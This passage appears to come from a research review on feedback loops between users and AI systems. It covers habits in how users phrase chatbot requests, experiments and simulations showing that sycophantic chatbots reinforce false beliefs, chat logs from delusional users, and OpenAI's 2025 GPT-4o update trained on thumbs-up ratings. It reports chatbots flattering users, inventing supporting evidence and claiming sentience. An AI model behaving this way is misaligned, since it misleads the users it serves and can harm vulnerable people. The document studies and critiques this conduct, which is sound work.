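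The limit also assumes that the model doesn't influence the people who supply fresh tags. If they adopted 41 percent of its bias, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did on average, the limit would rise from 5δ to about 8.5δ by the same reasoning. As that fraction approached 100 percent, the limit would grow without bound, even if people still did a fifth of the tagging by hand.

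## How quickly habits and agreement build up with chatbots

One cycle of a feedback loop can take only seconds in a chat, and users settle into a few ways of phrasing requests within about five conversations. Chatbots tend to agree with people from the start. In a three-week trial, an agreeable chatbot changed where people wanted to go for advice early on, and the change persisted. There is less evidence on how often users and chatbots keep amplifying each other, although this seems to have happened in some long conversations with people who became delusional.

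### A few phrasings for many tasks

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied how people's requests change with experience. They used logs of 139,535 conversations that 7,955 users had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models between April 2023 and May 2024, on a website that required users to agree to share their conversations. The researchers analysed only the first message of each conversation, which the user wrote before seeing any reply.

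They separated what people asked for from how people phrased it. In "Please write a Python program", the program is the task and "please" belongs to the phrasing. They measured the distance between two phrasings or two tasks much as Masood and colleagues did for videos, with 0 meaning identical. They counted a phrasing or task as a new type if it was at least 0.125 away from every type the user had already tried.

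Among the 2,032 regular users, who had at least ten sessions over at least 15 days, the average number of types after *i* sessions closely followed two formulas:

$$\text{tasks} \approx 0.645\,i + 0.898 \qquad \text{phrasings} \approx 1.004\,\ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450$$

After five sessions, these formulas give about four types of task and two phrasings. After 20 sessions, they give about 14 types of task but only three or four phrasings. The chance that the next session brings a new phrasing falls from 16 to 5 percent over the same period.

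Different users did not settle on the same phrasings. The average distance between two users' phrasings stayed at about 0.156, while successive phrasings by the same user were 0.08 to 0.11 apart. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people stop exploring because a chatbot gives a plausible answer to almost any request, so they get no sign that another phrasing would work better.

Words from a user's first five sessions were also much more likely to appear in later ones:

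| Text | Later use by people who used it early | Later use by others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hi" | 21% | 0.4% | 49.4 |
| "help" | 17% | 1.0% | 16.3 |
| "please" | 29% | 2.5% | 11.5 |
| "I" | 23% | 4.0% | 5.7 |
| The letter "b" | 9.7% | 4.3% | 2.2 |

The researchers tested 13 words and phrases, whose ratios ranged from 5.7 to 49.4. They also tested the letter "b" and the comma, which had a ratio of 2.4, to show how often arbitrary text recurs.

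### Habit or personal style?

A polite person may write "please" in the first session and the fiftieth without having formed any habit in between. Zhu and colleagues tried to rule this out with a regression that predicts whether user *u* will use a given word in session *k*:

$$\text{logit}(p_{u,k}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Prime}_u + \beta_2\,k + b_u$$

Prime*ᵤ* is 1 if the user wrote the word in any of the first five sessions and 0 otherwise, β₂ measures gradual change over time, and *b*ᵤ is each user's general tendency to use the word. Early use multiplied the odds of later use by 13 to 242, depending on the word, compared with about 2 to 3 for arbitrary text. The researchers conclude that early use matters beyond personal style.

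The regression can't establish this. Each person either used a word early or didn't, so β₁ compares different people. The model also assumes that early use is unrelated to the user's general tendency *b*ᵤ, but people who often write "please" are more likely to have written it in their first five sessions. Suppose 15 percent of people put "please" in 30 percent of their messages, everyone else puts it in 1 percent, and nobody changes. Those who used the word early would still use it later about 12 times as often as the rest, close to the observed 11.5.

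A simpler check gives better evidence that people change. When the researchers shuffled the order of each user's sessions, the tendency for successive phrasings to grow more alike almost disappeared. Shuffling would have made no difference if each user had a fixed style, or if phrasing followed Pólya's urn, where every order of the same draws is equally likely. Users' phrasing therefore narrows with experience, but this doesn't show that the first few attempts determine where it ends up. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not support causal claims. An experiment that gave new users different example phrasings at random could provide causal evidence.

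Another of their findings has the same problem. For every 0.01 increase in the average distance between a user's first four phrasings, the user was expected to keep using the site 5.6 percent longer. Varying their phrasing might encourage people to stay, but people with many uses for a chatbot might both vary their phrasing more and stay longer.

Switching to a new model seems to have loosened these habits. After GPT-4 became available on the site in October 2023, 246 users in the logs had more than three sessions with GPT-3.5 and more than three with GPT-4. Their last few phrasings with GPT-3.5 were very similar to one another, but their first few with GPT-4 differed from those about as much as a beginner's early attempts differ from one another. Some of this difference could have arisen without a new model. Users chose when to switch, and some may have done so because they had a new kind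 of task. More time may also have passed between the sessions on either side of the switch than between the last few GPT-3.5 sessions.

### How a conversation confirms what the user thinks

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when they are wrong. A chatbot can become more sycophantic toward one user through the text of the current conversation or stored memories of earlier ones. It can also become more sycophantic toward everyone when a company trains it on users' ratings.

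A conversation can have this effect within minutes. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out a rule for sets of three numbers with the help of a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Everyone first saw 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "increasing by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and their confidence in it, and they received another example between rounds. The median participant took 5.4 minutes.

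When the examples came from a fixed list of random even numbers, 29.5 percent of participants found the rule. With the ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions on how to choose examples, only 5.9 percent did. These participants' confidence rose about as much as it did for people whose chatbot had instructions to confirm their guesses. More people dropped out of the group with random examples, but far too few to explain the gap.

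Batista and Griffiths show that this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly from the examples. Let *p*(*h* | *d*₀) be the user's belief in rule *h* after the first example, *d*₀. The user names a rule, picking each with a probability equal to their belief in it, and the chatbot supplies a new example *d*₁ that fits the named rule. If the user wrongly treats *d*₁ as independent evidence, then on average

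$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

Users' average belief in the true rule therefore stays where it started, however many examples the chatbot gives, but each user becomes more and more certain of some rule. The loop gain is exactly 1, as in Pólya's urn.

The gain is higher if the chatbot always picks the most flattering evidence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The user starts out giving each side a 50 percent chance of being right, and in each round voices an opinion, picking each side with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth. With probability π, it gives the answer that best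 supports what the user just said, making one up if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random. The user assumes every answer is honest.

Each answer that supports a belief multiplies the odds of that belief by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. To move from 50 to 99 percent certainty, a user needs 12 more answers supporting one side than the other. With a chatbot that always agrees (π = 1), this takes about 17 rounds on average, and half the users end up certain of something false. While a user is still near 50 percent, each round multiplies a small lean by about 1.16 on average, because users are more likely to voice the opinion they lean toward and have the chatbot confirm it.

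Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each value of π. Even at π = 0.1, more users became at least 99 percent certain of the false answer than with an impartial chatbot. The paper cites an estimate of 50 to 70 percent as a rough guide to π in real models. Two remedies reduced false certainty without eliminating it. The first was limiting the chatbot to true answers, though it could still mislead users by selecting the facts that suited them. The second was making users aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic, which helped most when it agreed so often that they noticed. When the researchers combined the remedies, a chatbot that selected true facts misled these wary users more often than one that made things up, probably because its bias was harder to detect.

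The number of rounds depends on how strong the evidence is, and the researchers chose that strength arbitrarily. The simulated user also hears only from the chatbot. Evidence from friends, news or a doctor would slow the spiral or stop it if the user trusted them enough.

### Long conversations with delusional users

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) looks for this loop in the chat logs of people who showed delusional thinking. It fits a statistical model in which the user and the chatbot can influence each other, and those influences build up and fade. This model explained the logs much better than one in which delusion came mainly from the user.

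Users had a strong influence on the chatbot, but it faded quickly, while the chatbot's influence on users lasted longer. The largest influence over time was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. One likely reason is that the chatbot's earlier claims stay in the input for its later replies. A user's burst of suspicion could then keep affecting the conversation long after the user's direct influence had faded. If this explanation is right, starting a new conversation should remove much of the effect, unless the chatbot has a memory of the old one.

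Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. They used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21 percent misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after a message that expressed romantic interest or friendship. Affection might keep people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation might also be more likely to express affection.

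Both papers cover people selected because they had become delusional, so neither can show how often such spirals occur. Moore and colleagues also had no comparison group. Chatbots flatter people in ordinary conversations too, so it is hard to know whether sycophancy in 80 percent of messages is unusual.

### What memory adds

Most of what builds up within a conversation disappears when the user starts a new one. If a chatbot has memory, though, it can reuse the user's preferences, past decisions and worries in later conversations. In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue that a person at interaction 500 is therefore responding to a meaningfully different chatbot from the one they met at interaction 10, and that their own behaviour helped to create it. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how quickly the chatbot changes.

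OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. Memory can also reduce agreement if the chatbot retains a user's request for blunt criticism. Whether memory makes the loop reinforcing therefore depends on what the system stores and how it uses it.

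### When ratings teach a model to agree

Training on users' ratings can make a chatbot more agreeable because people like agreeable answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot made to be either sycophantic or not. People who used the sycophantic one ended up about 1 point more convinced on a 7-point scale that they had been in the right, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

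The sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial chatbots do. In a study published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but the models told them on average 51 percent of the time that they were not. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, overall, the models in the study affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

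These preferences could create a feedback loop. If users reward agreement with good ratings and a company trains on those ratings, the next model will agree with users more. Cheng and colleagues measured only the user's side of this loop, and the "dependence" in their title refers to people's stated willingness to return after one conversation, not to weeks of use.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that accidentally made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic. OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It later concluded that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had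 been limiting sycophancy.

The company's account gives the following dates:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began releasing the update, and finished the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly.
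- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The updated GPT‑4o validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so the update reached a very large audience even in a few days.

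Users' approval had also helped the update pass its tests. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The results suggested that the group liked the model. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and chose to rely on the users' reactions. Users' preference for agreeable answers could therefore influence both the training and the test meant to catch its effects.

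This episode covered only one cycle of the feedback loop. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, or about one every two months, and it withdrew this one within five days. The case suggests that ratings can push a model towards agreement in a single training cycle, but it does not show that the tendency would have kept growing. OpenAI attributes the change to several factors and did not publish a test of the rating signal alone. It could restore the old model in a day, but it gave no figures for how the conversations had affected users or how long any effects lasted.

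### Three or four weeks of use

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agreeable chatbot's influence builds up over time. They randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o, and the researchers reset the history after every conversation.

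Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from friends and family. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to turn to it as to the people close to them. The gap between their two ratings was 0.37 points smaller, on a 7-point scale, than among people with the neutral chatbot. This difference between the groups appeared early and lasted all three weeks, whereas in a runaway loop it should have kept growing.

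One measure, how well participants felt understood, did keep rising over the weeks, and it rose faster with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot had no memory, so the change must have come from the participants, who may have grown used to it or learned what to tell it.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), although they spent no less time with others. The researchers did not follow people after the three weeks, so it isn't known whether these effects fade once someone stops using the chatbot.

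This experiment measured only one direction of the loop, because the chatbot never adapted to its users. Outside an experiment, people can also choose how agreeable a chatbot is. Ibrahim and colleagues had another 500 people try short conversations with all three versions, without labels, and asked which they would like to continue with. Of these, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic version, well above the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but not that its advice was the most useful. Users' choices of chatbot style could therefore strengthen the loop even if the company stops training on ratings.

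A four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in 2025 is less conclusive. The researchers randomly assigned 981 participants to text or one of two voice styles, and to different types of conversation. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) reports that the trial's updated report found no significant effect of these assignments on the measured outcomes. Hopkins and colleagues emphasise another result: people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign how much time people spent, so heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use chatbots more. If both are true, loneliness and use could form a reinforcing loop.

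### Are chatbots a tighter loop than feeds?

Li and colleagues propose that chatbots may connect observation, adaptation and influence more closely than social media feeds do, an effect they call "feedback-loop tightening". A feed mostly selects from existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write a new answer to the user's latest objection. Users also tell a chatbot what they want or fear, while a feed has to infer this from signals such as viewing time. With memory, a chatbot can use what it infers from one conversation in another. Because people use the same assistant for work, relationships and shopping, something they reveal in one area can shape advice in another.

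Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about design, "not a demonstrated comparison of causal effect sizes". Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*. They expect users and chatbots to adapt to each other until users ask narrower questions and grow more confident without having learned anything new. They too call their claims conjectures.

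The hypothesis is plausible about how much information each cycle carries, but less plausible about speed. Pinterest's feed responds to a user's latest actions at every request, and a typical TikTok user watches about 90 videos a day. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, conversations had 7 to 20 turns. A feed may therefore complete more cycles in a day than a chatbot, even if each cycle reveals less about the user. Feeds also keep a profile of the user by default, while a chatbot without memory starts afresh with each conversation.

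Nobody has measured the loop gain of social media feeds and chatbots in a way that allows a comparison. Seven weeks of X's algorithmic feed shifted political views by 0.12 standard deviations, and three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot shifted people's preferred source of advice by 0.19. The larger chatbot effect doesn't show a stronger loop, because the studies measured different outcomes, and preferring a chatbot's advice is a much more direct response to using one than a change in political views is to reading a feed.

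## When early intervention is worth more than late intervention

OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within five days, which gave users little time to form habits around it. Stopping a harmful change sooner prevents some harm in any kind of loop. The argument for a critical window goes further and holds that the same correction costs much more, or achieves much less, if it comes later. It has four premises:

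1. The loop amplifies the deviation, so there is more to correct later.
2. The loop leaves persistent state, so the deviation doesn't disappear when exposure ends.
3. Correction becomes more expensive with time.
4. Someone can recognise the problem while correction is still cheap.

Estimates of the loop gain vary so widely that we can't assume amplification. Rough calculations gave about 0.16 for people solving knapsack problems with a model's help, and 2 or more for people judging faces. But early intervention can be worth more than late intervention even without amplification. Pólya's urn has a gain of exactly 1, and its first draws still matter most because every ball stays in the urn.

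Early intervention is worth more than late intervention only when a loop causes changes that persist after the cause is removed. Otherwise, removing the cause would reverse the deviation at any time. Loops vary in how much lasting change they cause. People who spent seven weeks on X's algorithmic feed kept following accounts they had found there, whereas YouTube's sidebar dropped far-right videos after a bot had watched 30 to 40 moderate ones.

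A feedback loop's effects on users can become harder to reverse over time, even when the model stays easy to roll back. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day, and it could probably have done so just as quickly a month later, but it had no saved copy of users' earlier habits and beliefs to restore.

Early recognition is the least secure premise, because a deviation that is small enough to correct cheaply is also hard to see.

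### Three meanings of "early"

"Early" can mean early in a product's life, early in one person's use of it, or soon after a major update. A newly launched recommender has few records, so its first users' choices strongly affect what everyone sees later. A service with a million ratings is past that stage, but each new account still starts with an almost empty record. TikTok accounts that began by watching 25 cooking videos had feeds full of cooking almost immediately. Chatbot users try most of their phrasings in their first few sessions.

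The model behind the Chinese sleep-reminder experiment helps to explain why new accounts are easier to influence. Luo and colleagues assume that the platform has an estimate of how much a group of users likes a category of video, along with a precision that expresses how certain the estimate is. A temporary boost to the category produces new evidence with a precision of its own. If the platform combines the two by Bayes' rule, the estimate moves towards the new evidence by the fraction

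$$\frac{\tau_{\text{new}}}{\tau_{\text{old}} + \tau_{\text{new}}}$$

where τ stands for precision. A boost worth ten observations moves the estimate halfway if the platform already had ten, but only 1 percent of the way if it had 990.

The precision stays low for a category that the platform hardly ever shows, however long people use the app. Someone with years of history can therefore still be new to a topic, and it is not too late to intervene early on that topic.

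A model update can create a new chance to intervene early, for all users at once. Qiu and colleagues studied 837,989 conversations on a website that gave access to OpenAI's GPT models. They measured how varied users' messages were on moral, political and religious subjects, and tested whether the trend bent downwards when the site switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could test. This would fit a feedback loop in which each version learns from users and then narrows what they write about.

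The evidence is weak, however. When the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users and controlled for differences between them, all six measures of diversity fell, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Over the whole period, diversity on these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. OpenAI may never have trained on these conversations. Qiu and colleagues call the results early-stage evidence and say they are not certain what caused the drops.

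An update gives a company another chance to intervene early, but only on what the update resets. A new model trained on records that the old model shaped will inherit some of the old model's deviation, and users will keep their habits. If major updates came about every two months, as GPT-4o's did, a company would still get several chances a year to correct the model itself.

### What delay costs

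In a balancing loop, the only harm from delaying a correction is what the deviation causes in the meantime. At *G* = 0.9, the deviation shrinks on its own, so a later correction is smaller than an early one but also prevents less harm. If harm is proportional to the deviation, about two thirds of the loop's total harm occurs in the first ten cycles.

In an urn-like loop, each intervention has less effect as history accumulates. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and the colours are level after 50 draws, it then takes 26 added red balls to shift the expected outcome as much as one would have at the start. The number needed grows in proportion to the total number of balls, so starting with more balls slows the relative increase. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, a given shift takes only 3.5 times as many red balls after 50 draws as at the start.

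In a reinforcing loop, the correction needed to cancel a deviation grows exponentially. At *G* = 1.05, cancelling it after 50 cycles takes about 11 times the initial push. The correction grows by a larger factor for the small urn until about the 75th cycle, after which the reinforcing loop overtakes it. By the 200th cycle, the correction has grown about 100-fold for the urn and about 17,000-fold for the reinforcing loop.

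Other loops lock in once they cross a threshold. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two technologies that both become more useful as more people adopt them. Half the adopters naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, they arrive in random order, and each takes whichever offers the higher payoff at that moment. At first everyone follows their own preference, so the gap in adoption rises and falls at random. Once one technology is far enough ahead, its popularity outweighs the preferences of people who would rather have the other, and everyone from then on chooses the leader.

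Suppose lock-in happens at a lead of ten adopters. From a level start, one extra adopter raises A's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent. An extra adopter still adds five percentage points after 30 or 60 adoptions if neither technology has locked in, but adds nothing after lock-in. Lock-in takes 100 adoptions on average, but there is about a one in three chance that it happens within 50. The opportunity to intervene therefore ends suddenly, at a time nobody can predict, whereas in the urn model it shrinks gradually from the first draw.

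| Loop | Cost of the same correction after 50 cycles, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| Balancing, *G* = 0.9 | 0.005 times, because the deviation has almost vanished |
| Urn, starting with one ball of each colour | 26 times |
| Reinforcing, *G* = 1.05 | 11 times |
| Arthur's model, lock-in at a lead of ten | Unchanged in about two thirds of cases; in the rest, a small push no longer works |

Arthur concludes that timing is all-important when returns increase with adoption and matters little when they diminish. After lock-in, a small subsidy won't revive the losing technology, and one large enough to do so will drive out the winner. Both technologies can survive, though, if the benefits of further adoption eventually run out.

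Delay also matters less once a reinforcing loop saturates, meaning that the deviation has stopped growing. Waiting longer still does more harm in the meantime, but it doesn't necessarily make the correction larger. The X experiment offers tentative evidence of such a plateau within seven weeks.

A one-time correction also leaves the gain unchanged. If a correction at *G* = 1.05 removes 90 percent of the deviation, the remaining tenth grows back to full size in about 47 cycles. Lowering the gain reduces the deviation more slowly, but the effect lasts. If a company let the deviation grow for 50 cycles and then cut the gain to 0.95, the deviation would take about 48 cycles to shrink to its original size.

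### The dispute over lock-in

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) doubt that markets often get stuck with a worse option. They accept that past choices limit present ones and that some choices turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known. They see a market failure only where people passed up a better option even though someone knew, or could have found out, that it was worth the cost.

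Liebowitz and Margolis mainly criticise a payoff table from the 1989 version of Arthur's argument. The first adopter would get 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, so chooses A, which makes A even more attractive to the next person. But B's payoffs rise faster with adoption, so if every adopter's payoff depends on the final number of adopters, B is better for everyone once there are more than 30. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that people who knew the table and expected a large market would choose B from the start. Even if they didn't, an owner of B could subsidise the first adopters and recover the money from later ones. Lock-in on A therefore requires that adopters consider only their own immediate payoff and that no well-informed party can profit by coordinating them.

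They also reinterpret a standard example of lock-in, the victory of VHS video recorders over Sony's Betamax. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS machines went on sale there in the summer of 1977 with a recording time of four hours, twice Betamax's, and were outselling it within months. Buyers wanted longer recording times and could easily compare them, and this outweighed Betamax's early lead. That lead may never have reached the threshold for lock-in, but an observer in 1976 could have known this only by knowing where the threshold was.

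This reassuring account applies less well to feeds and chatbots. Buyers could compare recording times in a shop, but users of a feed can't see the feed they would otherwise have had. When van de Rijt let people see both options, they drifted back to the better one, but some groups didn't drift back when earlier choices determined which options they saw.

The owner of a better technology profits by getting people to switch to it, but a company that corrects its own feed may lose money if the deviation was keeping people engaged. Liebowitz and Margolis's market remedy is therefore most plausible where the deviation annoys users enough to make them leave.

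### Collingridge's dilemma

An early intervention can only improve on a late one if somebody has grounds for it at the time. David Collingridge, a researcher on technology policy, thought people usually lack those grounds. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), as quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), he wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is obvious, he argued, change has become expensive and slow. Anyone who cites this dilemma as a reason to act at once also has to address his claim that people cannot recognise most problems early.

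The dilemma is harder to escape for some technologies than for others. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, risks have been easier to manage where people understood how the harm would come about, even if the technology was new, and harder where the risk depends strongly on behavioural, social or political responses to the technology. A feedback loop between people and an AI system depends on such responses by definition.

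Collingridge thought control was still possible and proposed strategies for it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists these strategies, which include keeping several options open, choosing technologies that still perform adequately when people make mistakes, and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. Most of them make late correction easier, so they don't require anyone to foresee the particular problem. For example, OpenAI was able to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o.

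Genus and Stirling add that experience with similar decisions can help people avoid big mistakes before much is known about a new technology. For instance, a company about to train a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings can suspect that users will reward agreement before it has data of its own.

### How soon a growing effect becomes visible

A worked example puts numbers on the difficulty. Suppose a new feed initially shifts users' answers on some survey measure by 0.1 standard deviations, and the loop gain is 1.05. The company compares *n* users who have the feed with *n* randomly chosen users who don't. A test at the usual 5 percent significance level has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference after *t* cycles if

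$$0.1 \times 1.05^t \ \ge\ (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error of the difference between the groups. 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent chance of detection, called power.

With 1,000 users per group, the right-hand side is 0.125, and the effect reaches it after about 5 cycles. With 100 users per group, it is 0.40, and the effect takes about 28 cycles to reach it, nearly quadrupling in that time. Those 28 cycles take four weeks if the system updates daily and 14 weeks if it retrains twice a week. With about 1,570 users per group, the company could expect to detect the effect at the start.

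The size an effect must reach before a test can detect it depends on the number of users, not on the gain. At *G* = 1.5, a test with 100 users per group would reach 80 percent power before the fourth cycle, but the effect would again have to be about four times its initial size. A test therefore detects a faster loop sooner, but the effect is no smaller by then.

Detecting an effect also doesn't show whether it is growing, and the case for urgency depends mainly on growth. In this example, the effect rises from 0.10 to 0.13 after five cycles. To detect that increase with the same power, the company would have to survey about 41,000 users per group at each date, assuming it asked different people each time. After 28 cycles, the increase would be large enough to detect with fewer than 400 per group. Surveying the same people twice would reduce both numbers, but detecting growth early would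 still take many more users than detecting it late. Even a large company may therefore be unable to tell a reinforcing loop from a small, stable effect during the period when it is easiest to intervene.

All of this assumes that the company measures the right outcome. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it tried out the GPT-4o update on users, so a larger trial would only have measured more precisely how much users liked the new model.

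### The cost of acting too early

Acting on weak evidence leads to false alarms. Suppose one in ten new features causes a harmful change, and the company withdraws any feature that shows a statistically significant difference. Out of 100 features, a test with 80 percent power would catch eight of the ten harmful ones. At the 5 percent significance level, it would also flag four or five of the 90 harmless ones, so more than a third of the withdrawals would be mistakes. Checking many outcomes makes this worse. With 20 unrelated measures, a harmless feature has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one test.

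Some early effects are real but temporary, because people react to something new and then get used to it. If an initial effect of 0.1 standard deviations loses a fifth of its size in each cycle, it is down to 0.03 after five cycles, while the growing effect in the earlier example has reached 0.13. About 1,750 users per group would usually be enough to tell these two apart. But after that wait, the growing effect takes a 28 percent larger push to correct. At *G* = 2, the same five cycles would multiply the effect by 32. Waiting for better evidence therefore adds much more to the correction needed in a fast loop than in a slow one, and a company may have to decide whether to wait before it knows which kind it has.

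An early fix can also outlast the problem it solved. According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes arrived at the QWERTY keyboard in 1873, after an alphabetical layout had made the typewriter jam. Employers bought QWERTY machines, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it, so it remained standard long after jamming stopped mattering. Arthur calls the layout manifestly inefficient for modern touch-typing. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the evidence for that, but even if QWERTY is as good as its rivals, a layout chosen to prevent jams still determined what later typists used.

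A recommender could similarly lock in a poor decision. If a platform stops showing a topic in response to an early scare, it gets no evidence that could show the decision was wrong. Arthur recommends tilting the process at the outset only where a government clearly favours one outcome, and warns that the eventual benefits of a technology may be hard to determine.

### Evidence on timing itself

No published experiment appears to randomise the timing of an intervention in a loop between people and a deployed AI system. Such an experiment might apply the same fix to some new users' feeds in their first week and to others' in their tenth, then measure which group ended up closer to users whose feeds never had the problem. Without one, the claim that early intervention works better rests on models and on comparisons between interventions that differ in more than timing.

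The nearest equivalent is a YouTube experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues that used bots. Delaying the bots' switch to moderate videos slowed the recovery of homepage recommendations but not sidebar recommendations. This supports an early window for intervention on the homepage but not in the sidebar. The experiment did not measure changes in human viewers.

Evidence from people is less direct. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that newer Facebook users responded differently from longer-term users when shown fewer like-minded posts. But they detected no overall effect, so this is weak evidence of how newer users would respond to a stronger intervention. The sleep-reminder campaign ran on an established platform, so it shows that a late intervention can have lasting effects, though these were the opposite of what the videos promoted.

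## How to detect a loop during rollout and interrupt it

Companies usually try out a change with an A/B test. They randomly give some users the new version, leave others on the old one, and compare the two groups after a few days or weeks. This measures the immediate effect well, but it can miss a feedback loop even with millions of users. The loop may take months to build up, or it may start only once most users have the new version.

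### Why short tests miss loops

A short test would have underestimated how much adverts reduce listening on the music-streaming service Pandora. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that varied the number of adverts almost 35 million people heard between June 2014 and April 2016. The groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0 adverts an hour on average, and each listener stayed in the same group throughout. At first, hearing 1 percent more adverts reduced listening time by about 0.02 percent. By the end, the reduction was 0.07 percent. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off.

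Pandora did not adjust the number of adverts in response to what listeners did, so it tested only the users' half of a feedback loop. Users can evidently respond much more slowly than the system, which may update within minutes.

A small test also weakens any loop that runs through retraining. Suppose 1 percent of users get a new ranking rule and the company trains a single model on everyone's behaviour. Only about 1 percent of the training data then reflects the new rule, so the loop hardly operates until launch. The new rule also affects the comparison group, because that group gets a model trained partly on the test group's behaviour. This may be why Pinterest's engineers saw a larger gain after launch than in their test on 1.5 percent of visitors. A company can avoid both problems by training a separate model on each group's data, but each model is then trained on less data.

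Some platforms also keep a long-term holdout group, a random set of users who get none of the changes under test. Collis reports in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of tests every day and use a holdout group to measure their combined effect over time. A holdout could reveal a loop that several changes create together, even if each looked useful alone, as the parts of the GPT-4o update did. To capture the system's side of the loop as well, the company would need to give the holdout group an old model and keep other users' data out of that model.

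If a company releases a new chatbot model to everyone on the same day, there may be no comparison group. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026), from Google, proposes comparing users who ask for different things, because new versions improve some abilities more than others. If coding improves a lot and writing only a little, people who mostly ask for code should increase their use more than people who mostly ask for text. Marketing and media coverage reach both groups, so they are less likely to explain the difference. The comparison can still mislead if programmers would have used chatbots more that month anyway.

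### Telling changed users from a changed system

A difference that grows over several months may come from the users, the system or the season. Google's search advertising team had this problem when studying "ads blindness", users' learned tendency to ignore adverts, and its opposite, "ads sightedness". In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain that these learned effects are often much smaller than the immediate effect of changing the adverts. A slight seasonal shift in the immediate effect could hide them, and the team found it practically impossible to correct for such shifts with statistical models.

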